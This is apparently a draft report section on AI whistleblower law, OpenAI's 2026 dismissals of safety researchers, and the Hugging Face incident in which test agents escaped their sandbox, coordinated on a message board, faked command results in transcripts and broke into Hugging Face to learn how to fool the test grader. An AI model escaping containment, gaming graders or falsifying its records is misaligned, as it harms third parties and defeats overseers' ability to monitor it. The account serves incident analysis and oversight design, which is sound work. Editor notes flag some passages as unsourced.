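The reviewer should read the file before learning how the case ended, and should also see similar reports from the same year, including those the company accepted. If managers turned down two warnings about monitoring and acted on 30 others, the two refusals may have been honest mistakes. If they gave all 32 employees who raised warnings the same answer about speed, the problem is how the company makes decisions.

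Such a file could hurt the company in court, and its lawyers may object to keeping one. A plaintiff could use it to show that a manager had quantified the harm and gone ahead anyway. This risk will tempt managers to write less. But without a file, the company has only its executives' memories to set against the employee's e-mails, and it can't show that it weighed the danger.

<!-- Note to the editor, not part of the section: I did not use the Straits Times page (S3). It reprints a New York Times story that the research tool refused and said not to seek elsewhere, and the researcher's question about whether it may be used is still open. The sentences on the Times story rest on your brief alone, so OpenAI's reply to the Times is missing; its technical report and its reply to Reuters are there instead. No page was supplied for the Shane Jones case, which I wrote from general knowledge and which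 needs a source check. The engineer's not-guilty plea comes from the state-of-AI summary. -->

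## Protecting staff who report, and telling a report from a leak

The tester who found the missing monitoring has a copy of the test settings. Whether the law protects her if she shares it depends on who receives the copy as well as on what it contains. Showing it to her manager is part of her job. If she sends it to California's attorney general, the law may forbid her employer to punish her. If she sends it to a newspaper, the company can probably dismiss her, even if everything in it is true. Companies call it a leak when someone passes confidential information to an outsider without permission.

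### Who may receive a protected disclosure

The table assumes that the tester qualifies for protection and that her concern is of a kind the law covers.

| Recipient | California's SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a US federal bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone inside the company | Yes, if that person has authority over her or can investigate or fix the problem | Yes | Yes, on similar terms |
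| Government | State attorney general or a federal authority | The authority her country has named; she need not tell her employer first | Federal regulators, law enforcement and Congress |
| Outside evaluator | No | No, unless the employer has hired it to run the reporting channel | No |
| Press or public | No | Only under set conditions | No |

SB 53 forbids developers of frontier models to punish a covered employee for a disclosure, or to use a contract to prevent one. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk. If she is dismissed and sues, she has to show only that her disclosure contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate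 reasons.

SB 53's whistleblower rules cover few employees, but an older California law fills part of the gap. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects any employee who tells a government agency or a manager about a suspected breach of the law. It should therefore protect a billing engineer, whom SB 53's rules don't cover, if she tells the attorney general that a large developer has departed from its published safety framework.

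The words "specific and substantial" could leave some justified reports unprotected. In the invented case, a 1-in-150 chance of harm was enough to justify holding the test for four days. A court might not call that chance substantial, so the tester could be right to report the risk and still have no protection under this part of the law.

The EU's Directive is the only one of the three that can protect someone who goes to the press. She must reasonably believe that her information is true and that it concerns a breach of EU law in one of the areas the Directive covers. Since August 2026 these have included breaches of the AI Act. She must also meet one of these conditions:

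- She reported to the authorities, with or without telling her employer first, and nobody took appropriate action in time. The limit is generally three months, and authorities can take six in justified cases.
- She reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, for example because the damage would be irreversible.
- She reasonably believes that going to the authorities would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

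An employee who had three days before a dangerous test would have to rely on the second or third condition, and a court would later decide whether her belief was reasonable. She would have no protection if the danger did not involve breaking a rule.

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties, and the Senate sent it to committee. In 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to legislate. In late October, with no such federal law in place, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026).

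The bill would cover contractors and former staff as well as employees. It would protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. It would also protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal the technology. A person who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could go to court if the department took more than 180 days to decide. She could win her job back, with double back pay. Employers could not use a contract to make staff give up these rights.

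People criticise such protection both for going too far and for not going far enough. The executives' worry about trade secrets seems a weak objection to this bill, since it protects disclosures to officials and managers but not to competitors or the press. However, the bill may not clearly cover unfamiliar risks, and its remedies are slow. A complaint could remain at the Labor Department for six months, and the model it concerned might reach customers long before then. The bill also offers no reward, whereas the Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. Double back pay may be little inducement for someone leaving behind shares worth millions.

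### Non-disparagement terms and the Right to Warn letter

Until May 2024, before California passed SB 53 and Grassley introduced his bill, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing vested equity, the shares they had already earned. After the news site Vox published the terms, Altman said he had not known about them and was embarrassed. OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity and released most former staff from the promise not to criticise it.

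On 4 June 2024, current and former employees published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* They argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes them. VentureBeat lists the four commitments they wanted from companies:

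- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or retaliate against people for such criticism
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent organisations
- to support open criticism and let staff discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

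The last of these is the most demanding, because it would protect some leaks. It resembles the EU's first condition for going public, but it would also apply to dangers that break no law. A company could reasonably ask who decides that the other routes have failed. Leaving the decision to the employee alone would let anyone who loses an argument publish, but a company given the decision may never admit that those routes failed.

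Platformer complained that the signatories called their employers reckless but gave few details. The letter was about confidentiality agreements that kept them from saying more, but readers still couldn't judge how serious the dangers were.

Some insiders have since resigned in public. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counts at least four senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI who did so around one week in February 2026. Staff who stay need to know what they may tell an outsider while still employed, and that question was central to OpenAI's dismissals that autumn.

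### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). OpenAI said they had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", but did not say what the information was or who had received it (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports*, 2026). The *Journal* later named the three as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

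Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine it. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives these details and quotes the explanations the three posted a week after the news broke. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said OpenAI gave him its reason orally, not in writing.

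*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece with two co-authors, adds to Wang's and Balesni's accounts. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, has more on Balesni's work. The table gives the reasons that the three say OpenAI gave them.

| | Reason | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
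| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it; she opened an email by accident and reported it within minutes |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He worked with other companies on keeping AI reasoning open to monitoring, and removed sensitive details before sharing material |

Balesni thinks the real reason was that the three put safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests.

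On 8 October the dismissed researchers published a four-page letter. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they addressed it to OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council, its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. They wrote that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond "the mandates of our jobs". They also denied being the source of a September article in *The Information* about how hard it was to monitor Astra. Much of the letter described their fears that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving evaluators much less access, and that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

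OpenAI said publicly the next day that it had dismissed the three after a "thorough investigation" found that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", CBS News reported. It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

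According to a more specific report later in October, OpenAI dismissed the three after checking their personal phones and finding that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Constantin describes both this report and the House Democrats' letter of 29 October, led by Representative Greg Casar. The lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They sent 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November.

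### What the two accounts leave open

OpenAI's account and Korbak's could both be true. A company can approve of an employee's talks with an evaluator and still object to how he conducts them, for instance if he uses disappearing messages on a personal phone. In that case, OpenAI would have dismissed Korbak over his contact with METR, as he says, but not for raising a safety concern, which is all that OpenAI denies.

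Korbak's reply that his job was to talk to METR does not explain the reported chats with Greenblatt, who worked at Redwood. Balesni's work with other companies might explain his contact with outside researchers, though not why he would want the messages to disappear. Many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy. But several authorities were looking into the Hugging Face incident, and a company under investigation may have a legal duty to keep relevant messages. If the three discussed the incident in those chats, OpenAI had a legitimate reason to object, though it has not publicly given that reason.

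The three say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. The two sides could disagree about that in good faith. Balesni says he removed the details he thought were sensitive, but OpenAI may have thought the rest was sensitive too.

Wang's case seems to have little in common with the other two. A company could fairly dismiss someone for reading an executive's inbox on purpose. But if Wang's account is right, OpenAI's own IT department left the access open and she reported the mistake herself. Dismissing her for that would teach other staff to keep quiet about their mistakes. OpenAI has described all three cases in the same general terms, so outsiders can't tell whether it disputes her account.

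Several facts would help to settle the matter:

- what information left the company, if any, and who received it
- which written rule each person broke, and whether OpenAI had explained it to them beforehand
- whether OpenAI had dismissed other people for the same conduct
- whether the three agreed to let OpenAI check their phones
- whether anyone independent of their managers reviewed the evidence.

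Koch treats the dismissals as proof that AI companies can't police themselves. On 12 September Altman had called it "a great idea" to give evaluators "employee-like access". About two weeks later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which developers committed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The dismissals followed within days. The timing looks bad for OpenAI, but a promise to give evaluators access doesn't allow every employee to tell any outside researcher anything. Koch is a campaigner, as AIWI's founder, and his article relies largely on the three researchers' accounts.

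California law would probably not have protected anything the three people OpenAI dismissed told METR or Redwood, because neither is a public authority. They might have a better case if they had also warned their managers about a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law and could show that those warnings contributed to their dismissals. OpenAI would then have to produce the evidence it has so far kept private.

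### Ryan Beiermeister and the "adult mode"

An earlier dismissal raised the same suspicion without any alleged leak. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president for product policy. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the next month that the company had accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". She had opposed OpenAI's plan for an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic material, and had told colleagues she doubted the company could keep teenagers away from it. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

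OpenAI has a stronger reason for silence here than in the October cases, because publishing its findings could expose the colleague. An employee can be right about a product and still have treated someone badly, so her objections to the adult mode neither support nor weaken the allegation. The useful test is whether OpenAI would have dismissed another vice-president on the same evidence, but only someone who can see the confidential file and comparable ones can apply it.

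### Why staff can't tell the difference

A company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, including people who work on safety. Some of those secrets protect the public. For example, an outsider who learns how OpenAI monitors its agents might help an attacker evade the monitoring. If filing a safety report protected an employee from every later complaint about her, a careless employee could file a report whenever she expected trouble.

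The company may also be unable to defend itself in public, because publishing its findings could identify witnesses, reveal a security weakness or invite a defamation claim. A careful lawyer would often recommend a short, vague statement whether or not the dismissal was fair, so such a statement can't reassure the staff who remain.

Staff will find it hard to judge whether their company retaliates against people who raise safety concerns. Suppose 100 employees raise a concern in a year, and the company dismisses 5% of its staff each year for ordinary reasons. About five of the 100 will lose their jobs even if nobody retaliates. If eight are dismissed, three may be victims of retaliation, but chance alone would produce eight or more dismissals in about one year in eight. Staff will hear about all eight, and even at an honest company they may conclude that raising concerns is dangerous.

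The company should still compare the two rates, and do the same for promotions and bonuses, because a gap that persists for years would be hard to explain by chance. But these statistics can't settle an individual case, so somebody has to look at the evidence in each one.

### Rules that protect both sides

**Written permission.** An employee who works with an evaluator should have a page that sets out what she may share. For the invented cybersecurity test, it might read:

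- You may share the test settings, the agents' logs and your own opinion of the risks, including criticism of the company.
- You may not share model weights, passwords, customers' data or unpublished training methods.
- Use the company's account on a messaging service that keeps messages for two years.
- If you are unsure about a document, ask the named contact, who will answer within one working day. Meanwhile, you may tell the evaluator that the document exists.
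- You never need permission to contact a regulator or your own lawyer.

Such a page would also protect the company. If an employee sent the evaluator a password, nobody could say the rule was unclear. But managers could write the permission so narrowly that the evaluator learned nothing, so the evaluator should receive a copy and be able to object to the limits or mention them in its findings. If an employee breaks an unclear rule without causing harm, the company should normally clarify the rule and warn her before it considers dismissal.

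**Limits on searching phones.** A personal phone may contain messages to a regulator, a lawyer or a journalist. A manager who searches it for a leak may find a protected disclosure, and could never prove that the disclosure didn't influence a later decision about the employee. If the company needs to look at messages on the phone, it should ask for the employee's consent and have an outside examiner review them. The examiner should pass on only messages that concern the suspected leak, and withhold any exchange with an authority or a lawyer.

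A company that dismisses an employee should give her a letter that states the rule she is accused of breaking, what she did and when, and the evidence that the company can safely describe. She should be free to publish it. That would deal with much of the privacy problem, because she could choose whether the public learned the reasons. If OpenAI had given Korbak such a letter, he could have published OpenAI's words instead of his recollection of a meeting. The company might have to leave out a witness's name or a security detail, but it could say that it had done so. The letter could also help the company in court, though lawyers may worry that the employee will use it there. Under SB 53 the company could have to prove its reasons anyway, and a letter from the day of the dismissal is more convincing than an explanation written after she sues.

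**An independent review should come before the dismissal** of anyone who has made a safety report or worked with an evaluator in the past year. The reviewers could be a non-executive director and an outside employment lawyer, neither of whom should have any part in the launch or dispute that the employee complained about. They should read the original messages as well as the investigators' summary, hear from the employee, and check how the company treated other people who did the same thing. The final decision should require the reviewers' agreement. If the company fears an immediate leak, it can cut off the employee's access the same day and continue their pay during the review, since losing the safety team's trust would be worse than spending two weeks' pay.

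An independent reviewer would have helped in both OpenAI disputes. The reviewer could have compared the Signal settings with OpenAI's policies, and could have examined the allegation against Beiermeister without revealing who made it. OpenAI could then have told its staff that the reviewer had seen the evidence and agreed. Some employees would still doubt a reviewer whom the company had chosen and paid. Letting staff representatives approve a short list of reviewers in advance might reduce that doubt.

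**Follow-up after the case closes.** OpenAI's retaliation check after 30 to 45 days could catch a sudden demotion but would miss a poor annual review or a smaller bonus eight months later. Its policy also doesn't clearly extend the check to safety concerns. Someone outside the reporter's team should ask her about retaliation after one, six and twelve months, and compare her pay, rating and duties with those of colleagues in similar jobs. If she reported anonymously, compliance can ask through the same channel without learning her name.

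The company should promise in its share agreements, as well as in a policy it can rewrite, that nobody will lose vested shares for criticising it, reporting to an authority or refusing to sign an exit agreement. It should also promise that former staff who do any of these things can take part in share sales on the same terms as other former staff. Shares in a private company are worth little to someone who can't sell them, so barring a critic from the sales would punish her almost as much as taking her shares. If a former employee publishes trade secrets, the company can sue her and prove its losses to a judge.

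<!-- Note to the editor, not part of the section: no page was supplied for SB 53, Labor Code 1102.5, the EU Directive, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, OpenAI's May 2024 exit terms or the Beiermeister dismissal. I wrote those passages from general knowledge and they need a source check, above all the Beiermeister paragraph, which concerns a named person. I could not confirm the federal bill's status at December 2026, or whether OpenAI answered the House Democrats by 13 November. -->

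## Investigating an incident and letting outsiders check the findings

Investigators need staff who will talk to them, so a company that protects people who raise concerns will find it easier to work out what went wrong. An investigation has to settle:

- what happened, and in what order
- when it began, which may be long before anyone noticed
- who knew at each point, and what they did about it
- which safeguards failed, and whether each was faulty, switched off or missing
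- whom it affected, inside and outside the company
- whether it could happen again.

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 shows that these questions are hard even for a company that publishes a lot. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills when agents escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Most of the agents ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and three outside investigators published 91 pages of their own, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

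### From the first sign to the public report

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's report.

| 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI's staff knew |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents write their first known file to an internal package server | No sign that anyone noticed |
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first known message there for other agents | No sign that anyone noticed |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server | At about this time, an internal team sees messages and forbidden internet access |
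| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator access to the server | After an alert, responders trace the activity to a test whose agents use the server as a message board; the test continues |
| 4–7 July | The server fails under the agents' traffic | Responders find the takeover, rebuild the server and let tests resume |
| 8–13 July | Agents get out again and, from 11 July, break into Hugging Face, which shuts them out on the 13th | Nobody knows about the break-in |
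| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is safe |
| 19 July | Agents take control of part of OpenAI's research systems | An alert leads responders to stop the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face, then the public | Responders have found the link |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports | |

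Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports that Hugging Face already suspected an autonomous AI agent when it announced the break-in. OpenAI had rebuilt a server after its own agents took it over less than two weeks earlier, but its report gives no sign that anyone there suspected those agents before 20 July. That day, responders following up the second alert found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and called Hugging Face. The two companies compared findings and realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

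OpenAI's account gives the least detail about who knew what. It doesn't explain why the leaders in charge of incident response never heard what staff had learned about the message board in May and June, and it doesn't mention the two employees' reported warnings about poor monitoring.

Forlini also points out that OpenAI did not publish any code or the exact instructions it gave the agents. Hugging Face's own account, published in late July, was 23 pages long and included specific lines of code. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's update at that time consisted of seven bullet points.

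### Preserving the records

When responders took the package server offline on 5 July, they preserved its storage. This was the right first step, because investigators can't learn what happened on the old server from a rebuilt one. But OpenAI told the outside investigators that the switch to a new server had erased the agents' earlier messages. It's unclear whether the preserved storage still holds them. The investigators saw none of the messages from before the switch and had to accept OpenAI's assurance that they weren't missing any critical steps.

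The agents under investigation may also be able to change the evidence. OpenAI copied the later message board on 20 July, a day after agents gained control of the systems that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but couldn't rule it out. Some agents had also found ways to make false command results appear in their transcripts, which record their reasoning and actions.

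A developer should copy each agent's log to a machine that no agent can reach, and do so while the agent is working. The log should record the exact time of every action. OpenAI's transcripts lacked exact times, so the outsiders had to estimate the order of many events.

### Keeping the facts apart from the blame

The person who advised on 27 June that the test didn't need to stop is probably one of the most useful witnesses, and has a lot to lose by talking. If the people who collect the facts also recommend dismissals, a sensible witness will say as little as possible.

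A company can run two inquiries, one to establish what happened and one to decide on discipline. The fact-finders promise that the company won't use their interviews to discipline anyone, except where someone caused harm deliberately or destroyed evidence. Otherwise, human resources must gather its own evidence to punish anyone. A careless employee may escape punishment this way, but the company learns why a reasonable person on duty might have made the same choice.

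OpenAI's report names no employees, which fits this approach, but an investigation can examine people's decisions without blaming them. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) complained that OpenAI had reflected little on its decision-making and safety culture. OpenAI answered that this report was about technical lessons and that the company was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

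OpenAI also hired experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to assist its outside lawyers. American companies often do this because it can help them keep the experts' work out of court, and OpenAI had to consider lawsuits over the incident. As a result, outsiders may never read the most candid analysis.

### Choosing the period

An investigation should cover the period from before the earliest known sign until the company has confirmed that no part of the incident is still going on. For this incident, that means at least 20 April to 29 July. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down everything running on the prototype's family of models, but on 29 July they found one more version and shut it down.

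OpenAI's report covers most of that period. OpenAI gave the outsiders a much shorter period to examine, from 26 June, when agents first gained administrator access to the package server, to 13 July, when the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. Almost all the data they received dated from 7 July or later. These dates make sense for a study of the break-in, but they leave out the weeks when OpenAI could most easily have prevented it.

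They also leave out 19 July, when agents running on a different unreleased model found what earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's concern that the public evidence does not rule out agents having hidden copies of themselves in OpenAI's systems after 12 July, though Patel doubts that they did. OpenAI says it removed the agents' known footholds and rebuilt the affected systems, but no outsider has published a check of that work.

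### Six days on site

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out the terms:

- OpenAI paid no fee, but supplied free use of its models, which the investigators valued at roughly $400,000.
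- The two sides agreed on seven questions, mainly about what the agents did, how they reasoned, how they worked together and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI asked for one of the seven, on whether the design of the test had contributed.
- The investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could remove anything else that wasn't already public.
- They could state at the top of their report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without agreeing on how to describe the gap. They wrote that it had not, except where the text said so.

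They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the prototype, which OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from accessing too. They interviewed nine researchers in some depth.

On their first visit, the outside reviewers had about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and they later had about 200 more. To estimate how much was missing, they took a random sample of messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

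OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search they could understand. This time they found the likely author of 99 out of 100 messages. If a tenth of the messages had come from agents missing from the set, a random sample of 100 would include at most one of those messages only about once in 3,000 tries. The test doesn't require trusting OpenAI's description of its data, as long as the message board itself is complete.

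The extra visits changed the findings, because the investigators learned only on the third that agents had faked some of their records. They would have missed this if they had published after the two days originally planned.

### What the outside report added

Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but no agent that actually alerted one.

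The outside investigators also corrected the usual account of the motive. OpenAI wrote that the agents had tried to cheat by finding solutions online. According to the outside report, the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers but wrongly believed that the program marking the test would also check how they got them. Most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool that program. A developer that accepts the first explanation might only hide the answers better, which would do little about agents that already have them.

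The evidence for this is good but more mixed than the headlines. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the marking program or access to it, but 89 also wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. When the AI picked one main motive for each agent, about 60% wanted to understand the marking and about 30% wanted solutions or transcripts. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully.

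The two reports also seem to disagree about the records. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors and automatic graders use. Wijk and colleagues found faked command results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they had. Both could be right if the monitors use different logs, but neither report explains the difference. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, so they couldn't ask about it.

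The investigators couldn't read everything themselves, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). They gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The model made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. They saw no sign that it had lied but weren't confident they would have noticed. *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the investigators warned this dependence could weaken the findings. In future, investigators could have another developer's model repeat part of the work. If the company doesn't want to send its transcripts to a competitor, investigators can run a downloadable model on the company's own machines.

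The investigators had no mandate to examine the other main questions: how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, how OpenAI ran its own investigation and whether its fixes were adequate. For example, OpenAI reports that the instructions it uses in its products can make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into systems during this test. This claim bears directly on whether the incident could happen again, but so far the only public evidence for it is OpenAI's own statement.

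### Whether such terms allow independence

Critics argue that an investigation isn't independent if the company being investigated chooses the dates it covers, supplies the records and can cut the text. Some thought METR should have withdrawn once it was clear that the agents had begun cooperating before the period it could study. They believed that by staying, METR lent its reputation to an account that left out the most awkward questions.

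The investigators reply that early access was very valuable even with these limits. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and kept adding data when they pointed out gaps. They think this set "an excellent precedent". Much of what they published was embarrassing for OpenAI, which supports their view to some extent. Platformer adds that OpenAI didn't have to release this much detail, so if METR had refused, the public might have had only OpenAI's report.

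The investigators' footnotes contain better evidence for the critics. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the three investigators write that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. This affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the tone and emphasis of their drafts. Wanting to be invited back can lead investigators to soften a report even if the company cuts nothing.

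So the report is good evidence of what the agents did that week, but weak evidence of how OpenAI handled the incident. OpenAI later dismissed Tomek Korbak, who was METR's technical contact during the investigation. That will probably make both organizations more careful about the next one.

### How air-accident investigators get their evidence

Airlines and aircraft makers have much the same reasons as AI developers to want a lenient incident report. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main set of international rules on air accidents, requires the country where an aircraft crashes to open an investigation or hand it to another country. The investigation is meant to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, conducts these investigations in the United States.

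| | Air accident in the United States | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the outside investigation | NTSB, under federal law | OpenAI, by invitation |
| Who sets its limits | NTSB | OpenAI set the dates; both sides agreed the questions |
| How investigators get records | They take custody of wreckage and flight recorders, and can issue subpoenas | They ask the company |
| Who controls the report | NTSB; companies can ask it to withhold trade secrets | The investigators write it; OpenAI can remove non-public information |

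The NTSB still needs the manufacturer's help, because nobody else knows the aircraft as well. It lets companies take part and suggest conclusions, but it excludes their lawyers and insurers and forbids the companies to release information without its approval. In 2024, Boeing gave reporters unreleased details of the NTSB's investigation into how a panel had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight. The NTSB responded by cutting off Boeing's access to the investigation's information. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI decided what the investigators could see.

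American law also keeps the NTSB's final report out of lawsuits for damages, although courts can use the facts its staff collect. AI developers have no similar protection, which is partly why they involve lawyers so early.

Even the NTSB can't recover records that nobody kept. In the Boeing case, the cockpit voice recorder had recorded over the accident, and Boeing couldn't produce paperwork for the work on the panel. The board's full investigations also often take a year or more. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra eight days after the two reports on Hugging Face came out, so an investigator of AI incidents would need to publish early findings within weeks. Annex 13's preliminary report, due within 30 days, is a useful model.

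### Terms an outside investigator should ask for

Until a public body has powers like the NTSB's, outside evaluators have to negotiate with developers for access. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. METR wants more access than it got from OpenAI. For the worst cases, it wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigation, run the models involved and analyse their training data.

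Based on what went wrong or nearly went wrong in this case, an investigator should ask for:

- a period that runs from the first known sign until the company has secured every affected system, with the right to extend it
- the right to add questions, including who knew about warning signs and why nobody stopped the work
- all relevant records, or a random sample that the investigator draws, and a way to test whether anything is missing
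- supervised use of the models involved, in isolation, and access to the training records that might explain their behaviour
- private interviews with anyone who has relevant knowledge, including on-call staff, and a written promise that the company won't punish them for answering
- redaction only for security weaknesses, personal data and genuine trade secrets, with a visible mark and a reason at each cut, and a neutral person to settle disputes
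- a copy of the company's own report at least a week before publication, so that the two sides can resolve contradictions or explain them
- a fixed publication date, and the right to withdraw and say why
- a return visit after six months to test the fixes.

A developer has fair reasons to resist some of these measures. The prototype is dangerous to run, its training data is commercially valuable, and outsiders could leak either. Supervised access on the company's own machines would remove most of that risk. It is harder to justify refusing the completeness test or the marks showing each cut, since neither reveals a secret.

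A developer may pass over an evaluator that insists on the whole list and invite one that doesn't. Evaluators could avoid this by publishing a shared minimum and refusing to call any investigation independent that doesn't meet it. They could still take on more limited work, as METR and Redwood did here, but give it a name that doesn't overstate what the terms allow.

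## Reporting incidents to regulators, and what regulators can do

Unlike outside evaluators, who have to negotiate for access to a developer, regulators can require a report by law, but only if the event fits a definition that legislators wrote before they had seen many incidents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California's emergency office concluded that the state's new reporting law didn't cover the break-in. OpenAI did report it to the European Commission, under rules that don't clearly cover it either.

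### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report every "critical safety incident". A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Four kinds of event count:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured as a result
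- a catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A developer therefore wouldn't have to report a foreign government's theft of its model's weights if nobody was hurt. SB 53 has a second definition for its whistleblower rules, which also counts a theft of weights that damages property, so staff can be responsible for managing a kind of incident that their employer doesn't have to report.

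The developer must report the incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether the company was using the model internally. The developer can choose to add to it later.

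Members of the public can't get these reports through a records request. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after weighing the risk to trade secrets and security. From 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual summary that doesn't name any companies.

Only the attorney general can sue a developer for failing to report an incident, and only if the developer had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In the hypothetical cybersecurity test, a two-week delay cost $1.4 million, so a company could pay less for hiding an incident than for taking two weeks to prevent it. Confidentiality probably does more than the penalty to encourage reporting, because a company loses little by reporting an incident if the office keeps the report confidential.

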